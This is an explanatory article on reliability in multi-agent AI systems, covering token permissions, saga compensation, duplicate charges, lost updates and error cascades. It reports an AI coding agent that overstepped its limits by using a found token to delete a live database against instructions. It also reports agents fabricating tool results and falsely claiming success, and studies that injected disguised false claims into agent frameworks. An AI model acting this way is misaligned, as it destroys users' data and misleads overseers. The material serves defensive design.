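The Drift attacker could use the tokens without making the chat agent do anything wrong. At PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, the agent itself made the mistake. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data.

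The agent almost certainly used a Railway token, although Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Crane reports that it was a Railway token, and so does Railway, whose account appears in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts include the same deletion command, addressed to Railway. Their agreement is convincing because the customer and the provider had reason to blame each other.

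Smith also says the agent searched for the backups and deleted them separately, whereas Crane and Abdelwahab describe a single command that affected both the database and the backups. Crane wrote before Railway recovered the data and believed three months of records were gone. Abdelwahab explains that the command had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later restored the database.

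Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited, while Abdelwahab lists versions restricted to one workspace or one project. Railway is better placed to know what it offered, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. The workspace and project versions also limit only where a token works. They don't limit it to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

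PocketOS had instructed the agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the provider's system has to enforce the limit. The incident supports this, since a token without permission to delete volumes would have blocked the command whatever the agent decided. Railway has since begun letting customers undo deletions made through its API for up to 48 hours.

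### Work by standards bodies

Standards bodies are mostly adapting existing login standards to agents. One group at the OpenID Foundation is developing a common way for systems to check with a central service whether to allow a request. Another is setting stricter requirements for company logins, including reliable ways to end a session. South also describes an experimental extension to SCIM, a protocol companies use to create and remove staff accounts. The extension would give each agent its own record and a named owner, so the distributor could retire a billing agent much as it closes a former employee's account.

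The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the token exchange standard, has also received proposals for agents. One of them, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), suggests a consistent way to record who is acting for whom across several kinds of token. This would help an outside haulage firm's agent interpret a token from the distributor. The draft is one person's proposal, and the April version was due to expire on 1 November.

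*AI Identity* (2026) reviewed the standards and found that authentication was their most mature part. The standards partly covered simple delegation but did not address delegation through several agents. Research designs such as *AGENTCAP* now propose solutions, but a company can't assume that its suppliers' software will support them.

### What narrow permissions cost

Careful checks take little computing time. In Donno and colleagues' test, the full set took a median of 5.11 milliseconds per request, or about 1.5 seconds for 300 refunds. That figure excludes network delays, and South notes that every exchange with a central server adds delay.

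People are much slower. If the employee had to approve all 300 refunds at 20 seconds each, it would take 100 minutes. South warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who face too many requests start approving them by reflex. The approvals would then still delay the refunds but give the distributor little protection.

A narrow token can also block legitimate work. If the customer is owed $240 for the crushed case and $15 for delivery, a token limited to $240 can't cover the full refund, and the support agent must ask for another. Someone also has to set the limits for each kind of task and update them as the work changes. This effort probably explains why so many tokens are too broad. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare issued new secrets for every service connected to its Salesforce system and began replacing them weekly, which is safer but creates ongoing work.

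South proposes letting software approve routine requests within fixed limits and send unusual ones to a person. The distributor could automatically approve refunds that are within the employee's limit, no larger than the order, and payable to a bank account that hasn't changed recently. The extra administration is worthwhile for refunds and deletions, but a broader token that lasts all day may be good enough for an agent that only reads stock levels.

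## How a change is carried out in several systems

An agent with the right permission can still leave a job half done. The distributor's order changes four databases, and one of them may reject its update after the other three have completed theirs.

### One database, and several

If the distributor kept its stock, invoices and transport bookings in one database, a program could group the three changes into a transaction. The database would treat them as provisional until it wrote a "commit" entry in its log. After a crash, it would complete the changes if the log contained that entry and discard them if it didn't. Other programs reading the database would find all three changes or none.

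Separate databases have separate logs, so a commit entry in the stock database has no effect on billing. Two-phase commit links the databases through a program called the coordinator. The coordinator first asks every database to prepare, then tells them to commit if they all agree, as Conduktor's *saga pattern for distributed transactions* explains. A database that agrees has to save the change, lock the affected records and wait for the decision. If any database refuses, the coordinator tells the others to cancel.

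The wait can block other work. Suppose the coordinator crashes after the stock database has agreed to reserve 480 units. The database can't commit, because billing may have rejected the change, and it can't cancel, because the coordinator may already have sent billing the command to commit. It has to keep the record for P-118 locked until the coordinator recovers, so other orders for the product have to wait.

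Two-phase commit could still work with slow language models, because ordinary code could run both phases quickly once the agents had decided what to change. The bigger obstacle is often that the systems have different owners. Every participant has to offer a prepare step and let an outside program lock its records, and a haulage firm has little reason to let a customer's software lock its bookings.

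### The order as a saga

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed the saga in *SAGAS* to stop long transactions, which could run for hours or days, from holding up shorter ones in the same database. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones that commit separately. If one fails, compensating transactions make up for those that have already committed. Programmers later applied the idea to separate systems, because each step only has to commit in its own system.

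If *T* is a step, *C* is its compensating action and step *j* fails, the sequence is:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For order 7731, the saga might look like this:

| Step | Change | Compensating action | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve 480 units | Release 480 units | Sales that the distributor turned down in the meantime |
| 2 | Send an invoice for $9,600 | Issue a credit note and refund any payment | The customer has read the invoice |
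| 3 | Book transport for 40 cases | Cancel the booking | Any cancellation fee |

Suppose the billing agent has emailed the invoice, and the shipping agent then finds that no lorry is available. Step 3 changed nothing, so the saga first issues the credit note and then releases the stock. The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the saga released the stock first and the credit note then failed, the customer would have a valid invoice for goods that the distributor might already have sold to someone else.

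A compensating action can also fail. If the billing system is down, the saga has to keep trying to issue the credit note, and it needs a safeguard against issuing two. After enough failures, a person has to take over.

Unlike a database transaction, a saga also lets other systems see its unfinished work. Between the invoice and the credit note, a sales report could count $9,600 of revenue that will never arrive, or a support agent could remind the customer to pay. Compensation corrects the balance but doesn't undo what people and other agents have already done based on the invoice.

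Dispatching goods is even harder to undo. If the customer's payment fails after the lorry has left, the distributor can ask for the cases back, but it has to pay for the return journey and may be unable to resell the goods.

The simplest improvement is to do the irreversible steps last. If the distributor books transport before it sends the invoice and the booking fails, it only has to release the stock. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that applies this rule to agents' tool calls. The software runs reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, immediately. It holds emails and money transfers until the rest of the transaction is ready to commit, and meanwhile reports to the agent that they are queued.

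In a test with emails, Atomix blocked all 500 that it should not have sent and released all 500 valid ones. This result depends on a developer having labelled the email tool as irreversible. Holding an action also limits the agent, because it can't use a reply to an email that nobody has received.

The researchers also ran GPT-4.1 on simulated retail tasks and gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. The agent completed 57% of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix and at most 7% with each of six other methods, including ordinary saga compensation. But restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work reached 53%, statistically indistinguishable from the Atomix result. Restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email, so Atomix is more useful for irreversible actions than for general recovery.

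### A timeout and a second payment

The saga above assumes that the shipping agent knows its booking failed. Often an agent knows only that no reply came. In this example, the billing agent charges a customer's card:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The billing agent asks a payment service to charge $9,600 |
| 10:00:02 | The service charges the card, but the network loses the reply |
| 10:00:30 | The request times out |
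| 10:00:31 | The agent sends the request again |
| 10:00:33 | The service charges another $9,600 |

The usual remedy is a unique request key, or idempotency key. The agent attaches the same key, such as `charge-7731`, to both requests. The service stores the key with the result of the first request. When the second request arrives, the service finds the key and returns the original result without charging the card again.

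The agent could instead check the list of charges before retrying. This works if the service has already made the charge, but not if the first request is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. The agent sees a timeout and an empty list both when a request never arrived and when it is slow. To be sure of making the charge in the first case, the agent must eventually resend the request. Because it can't tell the two cases apart, it will also resend in the second, which produces two charges if the original request is slow enough. Waiting before resending prevents this only if the agent knows the longest time a request can take.

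Li tested nine recent models in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and support tickets, and told them to perform each action exactly once. When the service had made the change but its reply was lost, six leading models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked first. They duplicated it in 56% of cases when the request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In the last case, the agent received no error, so it had no reason to check.

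Li then changed the services so that every action that could create a duplicate accepted a key. The four models in this test attached keys in 98% of cases, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When the models retried slow requests with the original key, none of the 432 retries produced a duplicate. When delays varied widely, a policy of waiting up to an hour before checking succeeded in 84% of cases and took 50 simulated minutes on average, while using keys succeeded in 92% of cases and took under a minute.

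Being able to check whether an action went through can lead agents to duplicate more actions if the information they get is late. The leading models duplicated 28–31% of actions they could look up, but only 13% of actions they couldn't, because they usually asked a person when they couldn't check.

Keys protect the customer only if the service enforces them. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran each business task twice, once normally and once with a lost reply. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, completed 83.5% of the tasks in the normal runs, but only 46.7% of those same tasks when a reply was lost. Commercial models showed the same gap between normal work and recovery. Attaching keys prevented every duplicate in the three workflows whose services checked them. Across all twelve workflows, however, 45% of the runs with keys produced duplicates, because most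 of the services ignored the keys.

### Two agents and one record

The second common fault needs two agents but no failed request. Here the customer increases the order while a support employee corrects the delivery address:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The sales agent reads order 7731: 40 cases, old address |
| 10:01 | The support agent reads the same record |
| 10:02 | The sales agent saves the record with 50 cases |
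| 10:03 | The support agent saves its copy with the new address and 40 cases |

The support agent has erased the ten extra cases without noticing. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a small test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry. When the last write simply replaced the others, agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

A version check prevents one agent from overwriting another's change. The database gives the order a version number, say 7, and increases it with every change. Each agent must include the version it read with its update. The sales agent's update creates version 8, so the database rejects the support agent's update, which is based on version 7. The support agent then reads the record again and adds the new address to the order for 50 cases.

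*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies such a check to agents that edit shared files. A rejected agent receives the current file and a list of what has changed, so it doesn't have to start over. It also gets a short reservation on the file, which stops two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work.

### A decision based on an old record

An agent can also act on outdated information without overwriting anything:

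| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The sales agent reads that 500 units are free |
| 10:02 | The stock agent reserves 100 units for another customer |
| 10:05 | The sales agent promises 480 units, but only 400 are left |

A reservation with an expiry time closes this gap. At 10:00, the sales agent asks the stock agent to hold 480 units until 10:15. The stock database checks the quantity and creates the hold in one transaction, so only 20 units remain free for the other customer. If the sales agent crashes, the hold expires at 10:15 and the goods become available again.

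The expiry time has to be chosen carefully, because the distributor loses other sales if a hold lasts all day, but a one-minute hold may lapse before the agents finish. The last step should therefore confirm that the hold is still active before anyone promises the goods.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for better coordination of simultaneous agents, points out that models' slow responses increase the risk of both outdated reads and lost updates. A conventional program might read a stock level and act on it within milliseconds, whereas an agent might take several minutes.

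*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which two agents caused an error without editing the same record. One agent was replacing a faulty version of a program that several services used. The other was making a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version 4.5 seconds into the run and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. The first agent repaired the original at 8.2 seconds but missed the copy, because it had listed the services before the copy existed. Both agents reported success, although the copy still used the faulty version.

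A version check on the repaired service alone wouldn't have caught this. The database would also have had to check whether the list of services had changed since the first agent read it. Such broad checks are expensive, because agents read a lot and a rejected agent may lose minutes of work. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten tasks with conflicting agents:

| Method | Speed, compared with one agent at a time | Text processed, compared with one agent at a time |
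|---|---|---|
| Lock everything an agent reads or changes | 1.04 times | Not given |
| Check at the end and restart after a conflict | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| Notify the agent and let it repair its work | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Agents without coordination were fast but passed only 13% of trials. The third method, the researchers' own system CoAgent, came within five percentage points of the results from running the agents one at a time. It relies on the model to judge whether another agent's change matters, and an inexpensive model misjudged this in 5% of trials. That error rate may be acceptable for a draft document, but for scarce goods, a hold in the stock database is safer.

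### What language models add

Conventional programs have all of these faults too. Language models make some of them harder to fix, because a model may change its plan when it retries, while a conventional program sends the same request again. An agent whose reservation for 480 units has timed out might try two reservations of 240 instead, each with a new key. The stock database would treat them as new requests and could reserve 960 units in total. In Li's tests, agents twice changed a key when they retried, for example by adding `-retry1`, and both cases produced a duplicate.

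Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect which key a model uses when it retries a request. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a timed-out request, its valid key and a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the second key as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covered only four software tasks, but its results are a good reason to have ordinary code, rather than the model, store the key and attach it to retries.

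An agent may also invent a confirmation. In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), GLM 5.3 FlashX ran into login and interface errors while handling a product return, then made up tool results and return numbers and reported success. If the shipping agent did this, the saga would record step 3 as complete and run no compensating actions, leaving the customer with an invoice and no delivery.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents invented a value or gave a false excuse for not having one 10–25% of the time, depending on the prompt. The main cause was that the failed tool returned no clear sign of failure. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut the rate about tenfold.

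Agents also report success when they have not done the work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agents that explicitly signalled completion, such reports made up 75.8% of failures on a set of simulated app tasks. Li's agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action. The orchestrator should therefore look up a booking number in the haulier's system before accepting that step 3 has succeeded.

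The third problem is that an agent may choose a poor compensation. To reverse the $9,600 invoice, it might delete the invoice from the database, even though the customer already has a copy and the accounts need a credit note. It might also refund a customer who hasn't paid. Two research systems deal with this problem in different ways.

### SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of agents. It stores each operation's inputs, results and reasoning outside the models' context, along with a compensating action, and keeps a graph of which operations depend on others. Separate agents with short contexts check the results. When a check or an operation fails, the system uses the graph to determine which operations to compensate for and in what order, then makes a new plan for the affected part.

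SagaLLM, which keeps a permanent log of completed actions, was tested in March 2025 on four planning problems, alongside Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1. In one problem, friends had to collect guests, a gift and clothes before a wedding, and an accident then tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 then sent a driver to the airport at 1:00, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. A log like SagaLLM's would have exposed the contradiction.

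Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also describe o1's schedule as feasible. They present individual schedules and explain how SagaLLM repairs them, but give no success rates. The agents planned journeys and dinners and did not change any business records. The paper therefore gives better evidence that the older models lost track of completed steps than that SagaLLM can reliably reverse a real invoice.

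*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) relies more on ordinary code. RAC records every tool call in a log. After an error, it retries the call if the fault looks temporary, then uses a model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, code goes through the log in reverse and runs the compensating actions. A developer can pair a tool with its compensating action, such as `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`, in the agent's settings or in the tool's MCP description. Otherwise, RAC uses a model to find the pairs.

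The researchers, most of whom work at the software company WSO2, tested RAC on tasks with failures that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Each system had three attempts at each task with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Respond to a machine that fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
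| Cancel two flights after a third booking fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In an extra run of the second task without limits on cost, SagaLLM made ten new plans and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code, which didn't run. But the run shows why a system needs to limit how often a model can plan again.

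The flight task is the most similar to the distributor's failed order, but RAC's result there offers limited reassurance because none of the systems succeeded in any of three attempts with the more advanced GPT-5.4. RAC still used a model to find the compensating actions, so the test doesn't show how well RAC would work with pairs chosen by a developer. Three attempts per task are also too few to rank the systems with confidence.

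A more basic weakness of RAC is that if it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having changed nothing. This is sensible for a tool that reads a stock level but wrong for one that sends an email. A company should itself label the tools that make changes but have no compensating action.

### What ordinary software can guarantee

*Agent libOS* (2026) reviews earlier systems and concludes that their guarantees about outside effects depend on explicit mechanisms with a limited scope, such as compensating transactions or stored records of completed requests. For the distributor's order, the division is roughly as follows:

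| Guarantee | Software that can provide it | What still depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One charge per request | A payment service that enforces keys, and code that reuses them | Choosing the right customer and amount |
| No silent overwriting | A version check in the database | Combining the two changes correctly |
| Goods available when the customer confirms | A hold with an expiry time | Holding the right product and quantity |
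| An attempt to compensate for every completed step | A permanent log and a fixed list of compensating actions | Handling cases that the list doesn't cover |
| No invoice before the other steps succeed | A program that holds the email | Writing an accurate invoice |

Software can also do harm when it retries requests blindly. When Li added a common kind of automatic retry beneath the agents, the share of tasks completed exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated requests before the model could check them.

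The strength of the model matters most when a check can reveal what happened. In those cases, differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates in Li's analysis. For slow or repeated requests, differences in service features, such as request keys, accounted for 81%. A better model therefore can't make up for a payment service without request keys.

*Mnemosyne* (2026) proposes that a model may only suggest a change, and that software must check the change against declared rules before committing it. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) lets a transaction commit only if it meets the task's conditions and keeps the data consistent. Both approaches depend on someone writing the right rules. Without a rule that 40 cases must equal 480 units, a saga could complete the order with the missing-unit error still in it.

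The distributor would do best to handle its routine orders with a saga that a programmer has written in advance. A model could read the customer's email and fill in the fields, and ordinary code could run the steps, reuse the keys and issue the credit note. The model would be more useful when no lorry is available on Tuesday but the customer might accept Thursday, because the distributor could then keep the reservation instead of cancelling the order.

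## How one error spreads through connected agents

The missing unit in order 7731 led to a reservation for 40 units and an $800 invoice. This is an example of a cascade, a failure in which other agents take one agent's error as input and make errors as a result. How far a cascade spreads depends on how often agents correct what they receive and on which agents read whose work.

### Errors along a chain

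In a chain, each agent works from the previous agent's output. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), each of 69 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and all 69 succeed slightly less than half the time.

That calculation treats every error as permanent, although a later agent may notice one. The billing agent might see that this customer always orders whole cases and ask about an order for 40 units. Let *e* be the chance that an agent spoils correct work, and *c* the chance that it corrects wrong work. If *q*(*k*) is the chance that the result is wrong after *k* steps, then:

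*q*(*k* + 1) = *q*(*k*)(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*(*k*))*e*

The first term covers results that were already wrong and stayed wrong. The second covers results that were right until this agent spoiled them. Starting from a correct request, with *e* = 0.02, the chance of a wrong result is:

| Steps | No correction (*c* = 0) | Some correction (*c* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 12.0% |
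| 50 | 63.6% | 16.6% |

Without correction, a long enough chain almost always ends in a wrong result. With *c* = 0.1, the chance of a wrong result levels off at *e*/(*e* + *c*), or about 17%, because by then agents fix errors as fast as they make new ones. If the distributor instead halved the error rate to 1% and had no correction, 9.6% of results would be wrong after ten steps and 39.5% after fifty. Better accuracy therefore helps more than correction in a short chain, but less in a long one.

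Both formulas assume that the chance of an error at one step doesn't depend on what went wrong elsewhere. This assumption fails when errors have a shared cause. Suppose ten agents use the same outdated case size and so misread the same 2% of orders. Only 2% of orders go wrong, instead of 18%, but no agent corrects any of them, so *c* is zero for those orders.

Errors are also not independent if one mistake makes the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by planting errors in a model's record of its earlier turns and measuring its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model became, and larger models were no more resistant. The Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, so it may matter less for current agents.

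*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs, in which agents rarely noticed their own mistakes and often never recovered from the first one. Harder tasks may explain some of this. The paper proposes a model with three states (clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed) in which survival over a long run depends mainly on how quickly agents detect an error and recover. For the distributor, the order has irreversibly failed once the lorry leaves, even if an agent corrects the error later.

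### What agents do with the errors they receive

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues measured something close to *c*. In each of 500 runs, one model answered a question on a topic such as DNA or the Roman Empire. A second model answered the same question after receiving the first answer, and in half the runs a third model answered it after receiving both earlier answers. Software split each answer into separate claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

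Errors shrank along the three-agent chains, with the average score falling from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected and 19.4% became less wrong, while 21.3% stayed false and 7.3% got worse. The correction rate is far higher than the 10% in the table above.

In doing this, the agents also lost useful content. They deleted 11.4% of claims and replaced or removed another 3.8% that had been correct. Accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769, slightly below the 0.792 of a single agent. An encyclopaedia answer can still be useful with a detail missing, but an order is wrong when it omits that the customer wants the goods only if all 40 cases arrive together.

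Some of the improvement also came from switching models. The published averages for each position match the averages for each model, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote third. LLaMA had the best score of the three models, so the last answer might have been better even without any corrections. In a separate comparison of agent orders, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it wrote last, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first. Later agents do seem to remove errors, but a fairer estimate of the improvement is about 0.09, not 0.15. The results also cover only two and three agents, too few to show whether the error rate levels off as the formula predicts.

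### A model for agents that read each other

Agents in a group can hear the same false claim from several others and hear it again after rejecting it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a model of infectious disease to this situation. It follows one false claim through a group of agents that exchange messages in rounds, and has three ingredients:

- β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading one message from an agent that holds it.
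- δ (delta) is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round.
- *A* is a table of connections, or matrix, in which the entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j* and 0 if it doesn't.

If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, the chance in the next round is:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

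The first part is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim but adopts it now. The symbol ∏ multiplies the chances that each message fails to persuade the agent, so the square bracket gives the chance that at least one succeeds. With β = 0.1, one message from another agent that holds the claim persuades the agent 10% of the time, and two such messages persuade it 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.

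While few agents hold the claim, every *s* is small and products of small numbers hardly matter. The equation then simplifies to:

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*)

Here **s** lists the chances for all the agents, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Whether the numbers grow depends on the eigenvalues of *A*. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some pattern of values across the agents keeps its shape when *A* acts on it, with every value multiplied by λ. The spectral radius, ρ(*A*), is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. In each round, the strongest pattern is multiplied by 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), so the claim starts to spread if this exceeds 1, which is the same as:

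βρ(*A*) > δ

In a fully connected group of *n* agents, each agent reads *n* − 1 others. If all have the same chance of holding the claim, *A* multiplies that chance by *n* − 1, so ρ(*A*) = *n* − 1. Now take β = 0.1 and δ = 0.35:

| Agents | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) | Compared with δ | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.3 | Less than 0.35 | × 0.95, so the claim fades |
| 5 | 4 | 0.4 | More than 0.35 | × 1.05, so the claim grows |

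Adding one more agent makes the claim spread instead of dying out, even though no agent accepts claims more readily than before. Growth slows as more agents hold the claim, because fewer are left to adopt it, and in the full equation for five agents, each settles at about an 11% chance of holding it. The model also works with averages and treats the agents as independent, so in a real group of five the claim could easily die out by luck.

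### Why the rule fails for a chain

Suppose the distributor's agents pass work in one direction only, from sales to stock to billing to shipping. The matrix *A*, with readers in the rows and writers in the columns, is:

| | Sales | Stock | Billing | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Stock** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Billing** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shipping** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

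If each agent passes an error to the next with probability 0.9, the error reaches shipping with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. But the rule implies that an error can't start to spread, however likely the agents are to pass it on, because ρ(*A*) = 0. Each multiplication by *A* moves the error one place along the chain, so after four multiplications only zeros remain, which means every eigenvalue of *A* is zero.

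The contradiction arises because ρ(*A*) describes what happens if the rounds continue indefinitely. Errors can circulate and multiply in a group with loops. An error passes through a one-way chain only once, but one pass is enough to ruin an order.

Xie and colleagues do define their chain as strictly one-way, so the problem affects their own results. They measured how a piece of text spread among five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each shape of network, and then looked for the values of β and δ that best reproduced the curve. The values of ρ(*A*) below follow from their definitions:

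| Shape | ρ(*A*) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (one hub, four others) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

For the chain, βρ(*A*) is 0, which is less than δ, but the text reached 92% of the agents. Adding return links can only raise ρ(*A*), yet the text reached fewer agents with them. The rule is still useful as a warning about loops, but it can't be used to show that a chain is safe. The researchers describe it as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

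The curves fit closely, but they are limited evidence for the model. The text was a meaningless random codeword, so the agents had no reason to reject it, which may be why δ came out near zero. The fits also start every agent at the same average rate instead of marking which agent received the codeword first, so they don't test whether the model can follow an error from one end of a chain to the other. Finally, β is supposed to describe the agents and *A* their connections, so β should be similar in every row if the same agents took part throughout, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92.

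### Six frameworks and a planted error

The same researchers tested six popular software frameworks for building groups of agents. They first planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the starting agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent relied on the notice, even though some groups included a reviewer. In the sixth, LangChain, 89% of the agents did.

In a second test, an attacker inserted one false claim into the messages while agents analysed data, solved maths problems or answered general-knowledge questions. The claim rarely reached the final result when the attacker stated it plainly, except in MetaGPT's maths tasks, where it got through in 46.7% of runs. It did much better when the attacker presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix. The fitted values come from these disguised claims:

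| Framework | Shape | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Final results containing the disguised claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 0.985 | 0.002 | 96% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 0.593 | 0.000 | 94% |
| LangGraph | Star | 0.470 | 0.000 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 0.220 | 0.020 | 42% |
| AutoGen | Fully connected | 0.363 | 0.002 | 99% |
| CAMEL | Fully connected | 0.270 | 0.010 | 100% |

The attacker designed the claims to be hard to reject, so these values don't measure the rate at which agents accept ordinary mistakes. The fits are also much less accurate than those for the codeword, and typically miss the share of agents reached by about 17 percentage points. The LangGraph and CrewAI networks have the same shape but very different results, so the way a framework routes and combines messages matters as well as who is connected to whom. The paper also tests a defence that traces claims from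 message to message, which in this model works mostly by lowering β.

In a star, an error spreads much further if it starts in the hub. A notice planted in the hub reached every agent in both LangGraph and CrewAI. A notice planted in one of the other agents reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because it could spread only if the hub repeated it. At the distributor, the sales agent is the hub. A wrong delivery date from the shipping agent reaches stock and billing only if the sales agent passes it on, whereas a wrong quantity from the sales agent goes directly to shipping, stock and billing.

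### How much the shape of the network matters

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors are amplified 17.2 times when agents work independently and 4.4 times when an orchestrator checks their work. These figures are estimates, based on the text that agents generated, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so they don't mean that 17 times as many tasks failed.

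In this study, independent agents can't pass errors to each other because they exchange no messages. A program joins their answers at the end.

The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same computing budget for each arrangement. The differences in completed tasks are much smaller:

| Arrangement | "Amplification" | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
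| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator with workers | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Orchestrator with workers who also talk | 5.1 | 45.2% |

By these averages, independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and an orchestrator with workers failed about as often as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the arrangements, the amplification figure no longer helped predict performance.

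The type of task mattered far more. Agents with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts. All the multi-agent arrangements scored 39–70% lower than a single agent on a planning game in which every step depends on the last. On common office tasks, which most resemble the distributor's work, the differences ranged from −11% to +6%.

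A check by another agent caught some kinds of error better than others. An orchestrator reduced the rate at which agents lost earlier information from 15.8–25.2% for single agents to 8.3%. Numerical errors, which include unit conversion mistakes, fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. When workers could also talk to one another, numerical errors rose to 26.4%. An orchestrator might therefore notice that a delivery condition was dropped but not that 40 cases became 40 units.

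### Predicting spread from each agent's response

A single β for the whole group doesn't show that one agent may question almost everything while another repeats whatever it reads. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each agent separately. Its method, REPA, runs the same task twice, once normally and once with an error inserted. A language model compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed. REPA then estimates how strongly changes in incoming messages alter an agent's input, and how strongly changes in that input alter its output.

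To predict the effect on the final answer, REPA multiplies these responses along each path through the workflow and adds up the paths. A small example with invented numbers shows how. The billing agent reads messages from both sales and stock:

1. An error of size 1 enters the sales agent, whose output changes by 0.9.
2. The stock agent reads that output and passes on half of the change, 0.45.
3. Billing's input depends more on sales than on stock, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It changes by 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.72.
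4. The billing agent passes on half of that, so the invoice changes by 0.36.

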